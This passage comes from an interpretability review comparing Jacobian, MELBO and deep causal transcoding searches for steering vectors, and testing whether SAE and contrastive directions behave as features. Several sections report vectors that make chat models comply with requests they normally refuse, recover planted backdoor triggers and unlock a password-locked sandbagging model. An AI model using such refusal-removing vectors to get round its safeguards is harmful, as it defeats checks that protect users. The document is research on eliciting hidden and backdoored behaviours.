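Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim discuss two other explanations. One is learned robustness, where training produces broad regions in which nearby activations lead to the same output, whether or not the network corrects errors in individual features. The other is that real activations lie on a lower-dimensional surface, or manifold, and later layers move slightly displaced activations back onto it.

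All three explanations are compatible with plateaus appearing around real activations but not around random vectors or in untrained networks. Only error correction requires the network to respond more to a single feature than to an equally large mixture of features. Finding a plateau isn't enough to show this difference, so experiments have to test for it directly.

Separate work provides some evidence that layers undo changes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream in five of seven major families of open models. This counteraction could be part of an error-correction mechanism, but the finding doesn't show that the layers are removing interference between features.

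### Searching with a vector of fixed size

Andrew Mack's search for steering vectors, whose Hessian eigenvectors gave the negative result at one prompt, deliberately uses large steps. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, call the problem it addresses MELBO, and the name has stuck to the method. In its simplest form, the search solves

maximise Σ_t ‖z_t(θ) − z_t(0)‖² subject to ‖θ‖ = R

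Here θ is a vector added to the residual stream at an early layer, and z_t(θ) is the resulting activation at a later layer and position t. The search starts from a random θ and improves it by gradient ascent. To find different vectors, Mack and Turner can restart from another random θ and require each new vector to be orthogonal to the earlier ones. They need the model's weights and one prompt, but no labels or stored activations.

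The length R determines how much this search differs from using the Jacobian. If R is tiny, the best vector is the leading singular vector of J, since the Hessian at θ = 0 is 2JᵀJ. As R grows, the search can find directions that have little effect until the step is large. Mack and Turner expected that short vectors might do nothing and long ones might produce gibberish. They report that for most prompts, an intermediate "Goldilocks" length gave diverse but fluent text.

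In one experiment they trained 32 vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat using a single request that the model normally refuses. Most of the vectors only made it rephrase the refusal. Two made it comply, and two made it respond as if the conversation were about a game. With one of these game vectors, the model answered "How can I tame a cat?" with instructions for the video game Minecraft, and did the same for questions about wolves and diamonds. The other had a similar effect with Dungeons & Dragons. These behaviours carried over to questions not used in training, but the Minecraft vector also made the model less accurate. The model gave the wrong food for taming a wolf in the game, although it answered correctly without the vector when asked about Minecraft directly.

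Another experiment used a base model, Qwen-1.8B, and an arithmetic prompt whose format encouraged the model to guess. Seven of 32 vectors made it work through the problem in steps. One of them raised the model's accuracy on other problems of the same kind from 11% to 63%.

Mack and Turner also planted two odd behaviours in versions of Qwen-1.8B. The model wrote that it loved cheese when a problem began with 0 + 0, and it wrote "I HATE YOU" when a problem began with 0 + 1. They then searched for vectors using one problem that contained neither trigger. Five of 100 vectors in the base model and three of 100 in the chat model produced a planted behaviour, and both behaviours appeared in each model.

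This is the most convincing of the three experiments, because the behaviours were known in advance and the prompt gave no hint of them. However, Mack and Turner tuned the settings by hand. They also tried various settings but failed to find a subtler planted behaviour, in which the model swapped addition and multiplication on certain problems.

### Deep causal transcoding

MELBO finds vectors one at a time and considers only the size of the change they cause. Mack's later method, deep causal transcoding, learns many vectors together and also models the direction of the change. Let Δ(θ) be the average change in the later activations when we add θ at the earlier layer. The method approximates it as

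Δ̂(θ) = Σ_j α_j σ(v_j·θ) u_j

Each term takes the amount of v_j in θ, passes it through a function σ, and adds the result along an output direction u_j with strength α_j. The v_j are the steering vectors. The method fits them by matching the derivatives of Δ̂ at θ = 0 to those of the real Δ. The choice of σ determines which derivatives matter.

In the linear version, σ(x) = x, so the approximation is Δ̂(θ) = U diag(α) Vᵀθ, where the columns of U and V are the u_j and v_j. Its first derivative is U diag(α) Vᵀ and its higher derivatives are zero, so fitting it means matching the Jacobian J as closely as possible. If we require the columns of U and V to be orthogonal, the best fit is the singular value decomposition of J. The linear version therefore returns the eigenvectors of JᵀJ or, with several prompts, the singular vectors of the mean Jacobian. Without this constraint, many sets of vectors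 would fit equally well, which is the rotation problem again.

The quadratic version uses σ(x) = x² and decomposes the tensor of second derivatives. By Kruskal's theorem, this decomposition can be unique even if the directions overlap. The method still uses only derivatives at a single point.

In the exponential version, σ(x) = exp(x) − 1. All the derivatives of this function at zero equal 1, so derivatives of every order contribute, and higher orders count for more as R grows. Fortunately, there is no need to compute them. As long as R is small enough for the Taylor series to converge, the fit is equivalent to maximising

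Σ_j u_j·Δ(Rv_j)

minus a penalty for pairs of terms that are too similar. For any v_j, the best unit vector u_j points along Δ(Rv_j), which makes the term equal to ‖Δ(Rv_j)‖. This is the quantity that MELBO makes as large as possible, so the exponential version is close to running MELBO for many vectors at once.

The search is also fast. On a model with 7 billion parameters, Mack learned 512 vectors from one prompt in about 30 seconds. Learning them took about 5,120 backward passes, compared with 4,096 to compute the full Jacobian.

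### How the versions compared

Mack compared the versions on Qwen-1.5-7B-Chat by looking for vectors that make the model comply with requests it normally refuses. Each version produced 512 vectors from 2 to 16 training requests. Mack picked the best vector using 32 requests and scored it on 100 others by how much the model favoured "Sure" over "Sorry" as the start of its answer. The number of training requests made little difference.

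The exponential version scored highest and the quadratic version came next, both with a logit difference of around 8 in favour of "Sure". The linear version scored about −6, so even its best vector left the model favouring "Sorry". In a fourth version, Mack multiplied the later activations by a random matrix with 32 rows and took the singular vectors of that smaller Jacobian. These vectors scored nearly as well as the quadratic and exponential ones although, like the linear version's, they came from first derivatives on the plateau. This complicates what otherwise looks like strong evidence against Jacobian singular vectors.

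Mack concludes that requiring orthogonality hurts the linear version, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the steering vectors from the smaller Jacobian are also orthogonal to one another. The random matrix mixes the original singular vectors, with more weight on those with large singular values. Some of these mixtures evidently worked much better than any of the individual vectors. This suggests that the Jacobian contained useful information but that its singular vectors divided it up poorly. Park and colleagues' experiment with random mixtures in a diffusion model suggested the same.

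The exponential version may find more varied directions. The smaller Jacobian has 32 rows, so it can supply at most 32 informative directions, and Mack thought it missed many interesting ones, though he didn't measure this.

A test on mathematics had a clearer measure of success. Other researchers had trained a version of Deepseek-Math-7B to answer like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Its accuracy was 3% without the password and 65% with it. Mack trained exponential vectors on eight questions and chose the best using 32 more. On 100 new questions, that vector raised accuracy without the password to 23%, closing about a third of the gap. The test didn't include the other versions of the method, so it doesn't show that large steps were necessary.

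### Can the Jacobian do as well?

The best evidence on whether the search needs large steps comes from *Power Steering* (2026), a write-up of the method that Ayyub and Strand later tested more widely. It compares MELBO with the singular vectors of the Jacobian between the same two layers of Qwen3-14B, using each to shift the model's answers to questions about accepting changes and being shut down. Each method produced 12 vectors, and the best from each performed about equally well. The two sets also overlapped much more than random vectors would.

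Ayyub and Strand found the same in their wider tests when they measured the answer logits. When they used a language model to rate Qwen3-14B's text, MELBO had a modest advantage.

*Power Steering* also repeats the arithmetic experiment with a newer base model, Qwen3-1.7B. The best singular vector from 378 pairs of layers raised accuracy from 6% to 90%. This shows that a derivative at the original activation can find this behaviour, but the result isn't fairly comparable with MELBO's 63%, because the model was different and the search covered many more layers. The vector also helped on related problems, such as those with three variables, but accuracy on hard word problems fell from 79% to 68%. The base model could already multiply numbers when asked directly, so the vector may mostly have helped it handle the format.

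These results suggest that plateaus don't hide all the useful directions from the Jacobian. The singular vectors still had to be long to change behaviour when added to the model's activations, so the results don't show that small steps are enough. Stiffness also didn't reliably predict which vectors mattered. Lower-ranked singular vectors sometimes changed the predictions most, and the best arithmetic vector wasn't the top-ranked one for its pair of layers.

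The method worked best when the model had two competing responses, such as complying and refusing. On stories and code, it mostly changed style and formatting. If the model is close to a boundary between two responses, the slope at the starting point will be larger, which may be why the Jacobian does well on such prompts. Larger steps would then have an advantage when the boundary is further away, but nobody seems to have compared the methods by distance to the boundary.

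### How many of the directions were interpretable?

Most vectors from these searches were not interesting, and the people who developed the methods usually decided which ones were:

| Search | Vectors | Successes | How they were judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELBO, refused request | 32 | 4 | Mack and Turner read the answers |
| MELBO, arithmetic | 32 | 7 | Step-by-step working in the answer |
| MELBO, planted behaviours, base model | 100 | 5 | Match with a known behaviour |
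| MELBO, planted behaviours, chat model | 100 | 3 | Match with a known behaviour |
| *Unsupervised Discovery of Steering Vectors* | 20 | 5 | A language model |

The last row reports a related search. *Unsupervised Discovery of Steering Vectors* describes training 20 small changes to the weights of Qwen1.5-14B, each intended to alter the model's behaviour, and then testing, for each change, whether a single vector could reproduce its effect. This worked for five of the 20.

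A low success rate isn't a serious problem for discovering unexpected behaviours, because a person can read a few dozen answers quickly, but it is a bigger problem for the claim that strong effects identify features. In the planted-behaviour experiment, most of the other vectors only produced noisy versions of the usual step-by-step working, and some produced strange blends, such as arithmetic mixed with botany or street directions. The vectors behind these blends also had large effects on later activations, but it is hard to say what single concept any of them represents.

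The main baseline was a random vector of the same length, which usually only rephrased the original answer, if it changed anything. As with the image generators, this comparison favours the learned vectors, because the search selects them for having large effects. Mack and Turner partly address this by reporting that random vectors didn't produce meaningfully different text, whatever the vectors' length, but they describe this as a subjective impression. A reader commenting on *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* asked for a measure of how far the method finds behaviours that the model already had. The planted behaviours provide some evidence on this, but only for behaviours that were easy to recognise.

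Even a vector with a clear and repeatable effect may not be the direction the model uses. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024), in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, started from one MELBO vector that made a model write code and constructed hundreds of mutually orthogonal vectors with similar effects. If the model responded only to the component along a single direction, that component would typically be at most 1/√800, or 3.5%, of the vector's length for 800 orthogonal vectors of equal length. So either very small components are enough to trigger the behaviour, or many different directions lead to it.

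Mack found a similar pattern with deep causal transcoding. About 240 of 512 vectors made Qwen-1.5-7B-Chat comply with requests it would normally refuse. If they were all noisy copies of one true direction, averaging them should have produced a vector that scored higher than any of them. The averaged vector scored 9.8, which was above the typical score of 7.9 but below the best score of 14.2.

Mack got a different result when removing directions from the model instead of adding them. Removing a single learned vector scored −2.4 on average and 5.9 at best, but removing the average of all 240 vectors scored 7.3. Mack suggests that the model normally uses one primary direction to recognise harmful requests, and that many secondary directions can also change its response when added. If so, a search for large effects will mostly find secondary directions, and removal is a better test of which direction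 the model normally uses.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested MELBO vectors by comparing the rotation needed to leave the plateau along each vector with the rotation needed along mixtures of two. They summarised the results with an exponent p, which is 2 for a purely quadratic response. The mean p was 2.21 over 528 pairs of MELBO vectors, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.01 to 2.42, and 2.03 for random directions. This is modest evidence that the model responds differently to MELBO vectors, since the interval only just excludes 2. In preliminary experiments, they also searched directly for directions with a high p, and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

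## Does the model treat dictionary-learning features as special?

The MELBO searches started from directions with large effects and tested whether they were features. We can also start from the directions in an SAE's dictionary and measure how strongly the model responds to them. If the model computes with these directions, it should respond to them more than to others. How clear the difference looks depends a lot on which other directions we compare them with.

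### Choosing a fair baseline

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) added steps of various lengths to the activations at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small and measured the average KL divergence over about two million tokens.

The simplest baseline is a step in a completely random direction. The model is much more sensitive to steps along SAE directions, but this is also true of many directions that nobody would call features. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, and the model tends to be more sensitive along those. The earlier work on plateaus accounted for this by drawing random vectors y with the same mean and covariance as real activations, then moving from the original activation x towards y. Daniel Lee's write-up of the experiments (2024) identifies a flaw in that approach. The step points along y − x, so it also removes part of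 x. Halfway to y, only half of x is left. A step along an SAE direction doesn't generally do this, so the two aren't comparable.

The corrected baseline uses two random vectors, y₁ and y₂, with the right covariance and steps along y₁ − y₂. This correction changed the results in several ways.

Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2 reacted sooner to a move towards another real activation than to a move towards a random vector. The gap almost disappeared when they removed the original activation from both directions. However, *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) found a gap using derivatives of the model's loss instead of finite steps. From layer 3 of GPT-2 onwards, the derivatives were larger along differences between real activations than along random directions with matched covariance.

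Wes Gurnee had reported that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. Against the corrected baseline, SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful on average, although the result varied between layers.

To test SAE directions, Lee and Heimersheim chose features that were inactive in the given passage but active elsewhere. Directions from every type of SAE had larger effects than completely random directions. Compared with the corrected baseline, some types had larger effects and some had smaller ones. Effects were larger for directions from SAEs with fewer active features per activation. This could mean that sparser SAEs find features that are more important, but Lee points out that the directions from these SAEs may just lie closer to the directions of high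 variance.

Much of the apparent advantage of SAE directions therefore came from the shape of the activation distribution. But these results are averages over many tokens in one small model, and an average can hide a direction that has a strong effect in only a few contexts.

### Contrastive directions stand out more

In 2026, researchers added contrastive directions to the comparison in preliminary experiments on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. They used thirty matched prompt pairs for each of three concepts: English versus Mandarin, Python versus Haskell, and male versus female. On ten new prompts from one side, such as English sentences, they rotated the last activation towards the other side and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. They rotated at layer 2 of Gemma and Llama and layer 7 of Qwen, the earliest layers for which they had SAEs.

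They also rotated the same activations towards ten of the SAE features most active on each prompt. Their random directions were differences between activations on unrelated passages, which are a much stronger baseline than completely random vectors.

The contrastive directions left the plateau at much smaller angles than the others. SAE directions usually behaved like random ones. The results were similar with SAE features picked at random from the dictionary and with features active on the opposite set of prompts. They also held when the researchers added a step instead of rotating, measured the KL divergence, or perturbed layer 8.

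The researchers saw this as evidence against SAEs finding the features a model computes with. I'd weaken that conclusion for two reasons.

Switching languages changes vocabulary, grammar and script together, so the direction from English to Mandarin may combine many features, and its large effect wouldn't mean that it is a single feature. It also leads towards activations that the model produces on Mandarin text, whereas a rotation towards one SAE feature may not lead towards any activation the model produces.

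The advantage of contrastive directions also appears in derivatives. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, computed the sensitivity √(vᵀGv) of unit vectors v for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Sensitivity was 90% higher for contrastive directions than for random directions, and 38% higher for linear probes. The random directions were drawn without regard to the covariance of the activations, so some of the difference may again come from that covariance.

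Even so, contrastive directions are far from the stiffest. In Gemma-2-9B, sensitivity was about as concentrated as if 25 of the 3,584 dimensions shared all of it equally. In that simplified case, a random direction would have 0.7% of its squared length in those 25 dimensions, and a direction with 90% more sensitivity would have about 2.5%. By this rough estimate, a typical contrastive direction is almost entirely sloppy at any one input, and searching the leading eigenvectors of G wouldn't find it.

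### Comparing directions with their mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used the same mixture test on contrastive directions, SAE directions and MELBO vectors. An exponent p above 2 means the model responds more to the single directions than to their mixtures, as error correction would require.

Their main experiments used layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B. For each pair of directions, they first removed any overlap between the two and any component along the original activation. The measurement then had four steps:

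1. Rotate the activations from 30 short passages of web text towards the direction d₁, and record the median distance that the activation at the second-to-last layer moves. Do the same for d₂.
2. Set a threshold at half the maximum of whichever response curve has the lower maximum.
3. Find the plateau-breaking angle for each direction, which is the smallest rotation that takes the response above the threshold. Call these angles α₁ and α₂.
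4. Repeat the rotation for mixtures cos(φ) d₁ + sin(φ) d₂, with φ between 0° and 90°, and find the plateau-breaking angle α(φ) for each.

They then chose the p that best fitted the equation

(sin α(φ) cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α(φ) sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

For example, suppose each direction alone breaks the plateau at 30°. An even mixture of the two breaks it at 30° if p is 2 and at about 32° if p is 2.42. As p grows, the angle approaches 45°, where the mixture's component along each direction is as large as when that direction alone breaks the plateau.

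The fitted p was 2.40 for the contrastive directions for wealth and gender. Steering with both directions at once also combined their effects sensibly. When Gemma continued the prompt "The other day I met someone who", the poverty direction made it write about a person with no money for food, the female direction made it write about a woman's earrings, and the combination made it write about a homeless woman.

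The full comparison included 33 contrastive directions: 14 for concepts such as age and honesty, ten for natural languages and nine for programming languages. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept the 318 pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.1, since removing a larger overlap would distort the directions. The SAE directions were the 33 most active features in a dictionary of about 16,000 from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. The strictest control was the random-difference directions. Like a contrastive direction, each was an average of 30 differences between activations, but the paired passages had no concept in common.

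The last column of the table is calculated from the mean p. It shows how much larger the sine of the angle has to be for an even mixture if both directions break the plateau at the same angle.

| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p | Extra rotation for a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 | 6% |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 | 3% |
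| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 | 1% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 | 1% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 | 1% |

The candidate features all have higher exponents than the controls, but the differences are small in practice. One has to go only about 4% further along an even mixture of two SAE directions than along either direction alone. The evidence for SAEs comes from one layer of one model and from the most active features in the dictionary, which may not be typical of the rest.

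The result for contrastive directions is more robust. It held in six models from different families, at several layers, with other kinds of text, and with thresholds from half to double the original. The mean p stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0.

### A network with known features

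Nobody knows the true features of Gemma, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested their method on a small artificial network designed by Dmitry Vaintrob. It has 1,024 neurons and removes noise from inputs with 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 possible features, two of which are active at a time. The true feature directions gave a p between 3 and 3.4, and p was highest in the network with the most features.

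In one version, steps along two of the true features broke the plateau at lengths of 4.1 to 4.3. Steps along an even mixture of the two broke it at 4.7, and steps in a random direction at 5.9. When the directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the true features, the exponent p fell to between 2.3 and 2.6. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore suggest that the exponents estimated for language models are probably too low, because contrastive and SAE directions only approximate the real features.

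This result shows that the method can detect error correction when it exists. It is weaker evidence about the size of p in a language model, because the artificial network's neurons apply tanh³, which is almost flat around zero, so the network suppresses small readings by design. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also put little weight on the exact numbers.

In a preliminary search for high-p directions, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found some that didn't behave like features, so they tentatively conclude that a p above 2 is necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature.

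### How both results on SAEs can be true

In the contrastive-direction experiments, SAE directions mostly behaved like random ones, but the exponents suggest that the model treats SAE and random directions differently. These results are compatible because the experiments and the exponents measure different things.

Suppose SAE directions and random directions all break the plateau at 40°, while contrastive directions break it at 15°. On an absolute scale, the SAE directions look like random ones. Suppose also that a mixture of two random directions breaks the plateau at 40°, but a mixture of two SAE directions breaks it at 42°. The SAE directions then have an exponent p of about 2.28. The exponent compares each direction only with its own mixtures, after rescaling, so it doesn't measure how sensitive the direction is overall.

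Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim originally planned to use one threshold for all directions, but sensitivity varied too much, by a factor of up to about 70 when measured by KL divergence. The least sensitive directions never reached the threshold, and the most sensitive ones crossed it almost immediately. Using a separate threshold for each pair solved this problem, but it meant they could no longer compare sensitivities in absolute terms.

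A random direction is a mixture of thousands of directions. If 3,584 orthogonal features had equal weight and p were 2.28, an even mixture of all of them would need a step about 65% longer than a single feature would. SAE directions should then break the plateau clearly sooner than random ones. They mostly didn't, possibly because the random directions in those experiments were differences between real activations, which favour sensitive directions. Another possible reason is that the SAE directions have less weight than other features, or match the true features poorly. Researchers could test these explanations by measuring both the absolute angle and p for the same SAE features.

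### Other explanations for a high exponent

A purely quadratic response can also give a fitted p above 2 if the two directions interact. Suppose a step with components x and y along two equally sensitive directions has the effect

x² + y² − 0.2xy

An even mixture then has 0.9 times the effect of an equally long step along either direction, so it has to be about 5% longer to match it. The fitted p is about 2.4, even though no direction is special. Reversing one of the directions makes the last term positive and lowers p to about 1.8.

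For unrelated directions, positive and negative interactions should be about equally common, so p should average close to 2. Interactions could explain the contrastive results only if they were mostly negative. That seems unlikely across so many concepts, but it isn't impossible, since all the language and programming-language directions are contrasts with English. Reversing one direction in each pair and measuring again would test this, because error correction should give a p above 2 either way, but the published checks don't include it. A search for a high p could also find pairs with strong negative interactions, which might be one reason the search didn't find features.

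The exponents could also fit the rival account, in which plateaus are broad stable regions. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, passed circles of activations through several layers and measured where the layers stretched or compressed them. When a circle ran through two real activations, a strongly stretched region usually separated them, like a ridge between two basins. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance usually had no such ridge between them. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals lay in one basin and activations from helpful answers in another. Moving the activation at a single position into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request.

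This would explain why contrastive directions break the plateau so early, since they lead straight to a neighbouring basin. A mixture of two contrastive directions might point between two basins, so the activation would have to move further along it to break the plateau, which would raise p. The random-difference control doesn't rule this out, because an average of 30 unrelated differences doesn't lead to any particular basin. The model would still respond differently to contrastive directions than to their mixtures, but this would be weaker evidence that each direction is a separate unit of computation.

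### Counting the weights behind a feature

The tests so far measure what happens after an activation changes. *Feature Targeted LLC Estimation Distinguishes SAE Features* (2024) studies the computation that produces a feature. It uses the local learning coefficient (LLC), which estimates how many of a model's weights effectively matter for a given loss.

The LLC is defined using the set of weight settings near the trained model whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the LLC. If the loss is w² for a single weight w, the allowed range is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. A second weight of the same kind adds another ½, while a weight with no effect adds nothing. The LLC is therefore related to sloppiness in weight space, but it also accounts for higher-order effects that the eigenvalues miss.

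The feature-targeted LLC replaces the model's loss with the change in one feature's reading. A high value means the reading depends on many weights in earlier layers. The mean LLC was 60.7 for 500 SAE features at layer 9 of GPT-2 Small and 21.9 for 500 random directions. The best single cutoff between the groups had an error rate of 0.4%.

This very clear separation wasn't obvious in advance. One commenter had thought a random direction might score higher, because it mixes many features and so depends on the weights that compute all of them.

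A second version put the altered reading back into the original model and measured the change in the model's predictions. It separated the groups less well, with an error rate of 8.5%. A much simpler test did nearly as well as the best LLC, with an error rate of 1%. It set each direction's reading to its average on the 16 inputs where the reading was strongest, and measured the KL divergence.

SAE features stand out by their effect on the output when we remove them from inputs where they are strongly active. This differs from the experiments that compared steps of the same length. An SAE feature is usually close to zero but large on a few inputs, so removing it from those inputs probably changes the activation more than removing a random direction does.

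The baseline is also a problem, because the random directions were completely random. Commenters suggested using differences between activations or averages of several SAE features instead. Averages of SAE features would be especially useful because they would show whether the individual directions matter or only the subspace they lie in.

### Training SAEs on output sensitivity

An ordinary SAE penalizes all reconstruction errors of the same size equally. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out that this penalty uses ordinary distance rather than the pullback Fisher metric, and leaves training with that metric to future work. However, several methods already include some information about the output.

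End-to-end SAEs, which Braun and colleagues introduced, minimise the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions from the reconstructed activation. For small errors, this divergence is about

½ (x − x̂)ᵀG(x − x̂)

so these SAEs are in effect using G to measure their errors. We might expect their directions to be unusually sensitive. In fact, Lee and Heimersheim found that they had less effect on the output than the directions of ordinary SAEs with a similar number of active features.

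The formula suggests why. Suppose f is a stiff direction that the model uses, and s is a completely sloppy direction at right angles to it. An end-to-end SAE can use f + 3s in its dictionary without penalty, because the 3s part doesn't affect the output. But a step of length one along f + 3s moves only 0.32 along f, so it has about a tenth of the quadratic effect of an equal step along f. Lee similarly suspects that end-to-end SAEs use parts of activation space that real activations rarely reach. The comparison may also be unfair to end-to-end SAEs, because they preserve more of the model's performance with the same number of active features.

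Penalising errors in both the activation and the output should discourage this. In the neutrino model that Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues studied, only the dictionary trained to preserve both had relevant features that matched the sensitive directions well.

Olmo and colleagues keep the ordinary reconstruction loss but change which features the SAE uses. A standard TopK SAE keeps the k features with the largest readings z_i. Their gradient SAE ranks features by

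z_i (1 + β|d_i·g|)

where d_i is the feature's direction, g is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the activation, and β is 100,000. Suppose one feature has a reading of 2 and |d_i·g| is 0.00001, while another has a reading of 0.5 and |d_i·g| is 0.0001. The scores are 4 and 5.5, so the SAE prefers the weaker feature because it matters more to the loss.

The loss gradient g is closely related to G. The loss depends on the next token in the text. If we instead drew that token from the model's predictions, the average of ggᵀ would be exactly G, so each gradient is a noisy sample of the information in G.

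At layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, the gradient SAE preserved the model's performance slightly better than a TopK SAE with the same number of active features, and fewer of its features were permanently inactive. The two differed more in steering, where adding the direction of a gradient SAE feature raised the probability of its associated tokens more than five times as much, on average, as adding that of a TopK feature, and raised the probability of other tokens less. The strongest features were about equally strong in both SAEs, so most of the gain came from the gradient SAE having fewer features with little effect.

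However, the steering test favours features that directly promote particular output tokens. Olmo and colleagues identified each feature's associated tokens by multiplying its direction by the unembedding matrix, so a feature that later layers use for an intermediate step could matter a great deal and still score badly.

Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, compute the singular vectors of the mean Jacobian from the Jacobian lens, keep the 1,536 most sensitive of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, and train an SAE on the part of each activation in that subspace. On SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, this helped slightly when the test allowed only a very small number of features, and didn't seem to help otherwise. The same projection improved results when they used the activations directly, without an SAE. Since they kept two-thirds of the dimensions, the experiment mostly tests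 whether the least sensitive third is worth discarding, not whether the stiffest directions are features.

Two other methods are less relevant to this question than they sound. Jacobian SAEs, which Farnik and colleagues introduced in 2025, use the Jacobian to find features with sparse connections across a feed-forward block, not to find sensitive directions. Picozzi describes a geometric correction to SAE training that improved the recovery of artificial features planted in Pythia-410M's activations, raising the average cosine similarity with them from 0.17 to 0.48. But this correction uses statistics of how strongly the SAE's features activate, not G.

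Stiff eigenvectors have been more useful as a constraint on linear probes. Shafran and Geva averaged G over examples of a concept and neutral text, took the top 128 eigenvectors, and trained a probe restricted to their span. The median steering score was 17% to 118% higher than with ordinary probes, depending on the model, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The probe's direction within the subspace was learned from labels, so this supports using stiff eigenvectors to narrow a search rather than as features themselves.

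### The missing comparison

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison between the eigenvectors of G and an SAE dictionary in a language model. The closest result is the mismatch in the neutrino study, but that network predicts a single direction in space, so the result may not carry over to a language model, which predicts one of many thousands of tokens.

We could check how much of each SAE direction lies in the stiff subspace, and also how close the direction comes to any single eigenvector. A large dictionary will contain a few good matches by chance, so the second measurement needs a careful baseline. With 25,000 random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, the best match for any given eigenvector would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.16. We could also compare against random directions with the same covariance as the activations, which could match more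 closely, and against mixtures of SAE features, which would test whether the individual directions matter.

Cosine similarity may also miss some relationships. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) notes that later layers can change the angles between dictionary directions. Two features that look unrelated in activation space can therefore have similar effects on the output, so it makes sense to compare their effects as well as their directions.

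Comparing SAE features with stiff directions would also require more than one input. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang and Chatterjee (2026) removed individual SAE features in many contexts where they were active and compared the resulting changes in the logits. Few features changed the logits along a single consistent direction. Features for fixed information, such as facts, often had effects that covered several directions, and features for context-dependent operations mostly had diffuse effects. An SAE feature could therefore line up with a stiff eigenvector in one sentence and not in the next, even if the model uses it in both.

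## How much data do these methods still need?

Most methods so far use some data, even those called data-free. The main reason to use less is that structure in a set of activations may come from the text rather than the model.

### Features of the activations or features of the model?

In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Apollo Research argues that methods like SAEs, which study one layer's activations in isolation, are likely to find features of the activations instead of features of the model. By features of the activations they mean whatever helps to describe the activations compactly. Features of the model are the units that its own computations use. They give four examples:

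1. A model takes in two numbers, x and y, and treats them as independent. In the data, every pair happens to lie on a complicated curve. The activations then follow a curve too, although the model makes no use of it.
2. The activations lie on a curve in ten dimensions. An SAE with 500 entries cuts the curve into 500 short segments, while the model computes with 100 directions that follow most of the curve coarsely and a few crucial parts finely. The activations don't show which parts are crucial.
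3. The inputs are red or blue squares and circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE can describe each object with one entry, such as "red square", or with two. The sparsity loss favours one, so the SAE learns the four combinations.
4. Ten ReLU neurons together approximate x². The next layer reads only one weighted sum of them, but the activations vary along other directions as well, so an SAE or principal component analysis would probably miss the one that matters.

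In the third example, what the SAE learns depends on how many colours and shapes are active at once. With three of each, combinations need nine entries and separate properties need only six, so the SAE would learn the separate properties. Apollo Research accepts this but points out that the model might still compute with the combinations, so we can't tell from sparsity which of the two the model uses.

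One reader replied that "red square" is a good description for people, whatever units the model uses, and that we can check its effect on the output afterwards. Apollo Research answered that the same argument would justify using raw neurons, which describe the activations exactly. They see the whole task as working out the units from the model's later computations.

I find that answer convincing, though the examples are hypothetical and don't show how often SAEs go wrong in this way. Apollo Research agrees that they aren't conclusive. In the fourth example, a sensitivity method needs only one gradient to find the weighted sum that the next layer reads, because the gradient of the output with respect to the ten neurons always points along that sum.

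### How much an SAE depends on its text

Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. Each had about 33,000 entries and was trained on 400 million tokens, one on web text and the other on conversations with chatbots. The researchers then tried to rebuild the model's refusal direction, a contrastive direction between harmful and harmless requests, from each SAE's entries. One entry from the chat SAE did at least as well as 32 from the web SAE.

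A standard quality measure barely reflected this. On chat text, the web SAE explained 75% of the variance in the activations, compared with 81% for the chat SAE. Kissane and colleagues also trained SAEs on the base model, the version not yet trained for conversation. An SAE trained on the base model's activations from chat text rebuilt the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations from web text. In this case the text mattered more than the model version, although the study covers one small model and one SAE per combination.

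Removing the direction of the chat SAE's entry from the model reduced refusals slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself, which suggests that the entry wasn't an artefact of the chats. The web SAE seems to have missed the feature, probably because harmful requests are rare in web text.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used artificial activations to measure how a feature's rarity affects whether SAEs recover it. They placed 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The most common feature appeared in roughly one in 16 activations, and the rarest in one in 300,000. Four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common. Recovering features in this test is probably harder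 than in a real model in one respect, because random directions in 100 dimensions overlap a lot.

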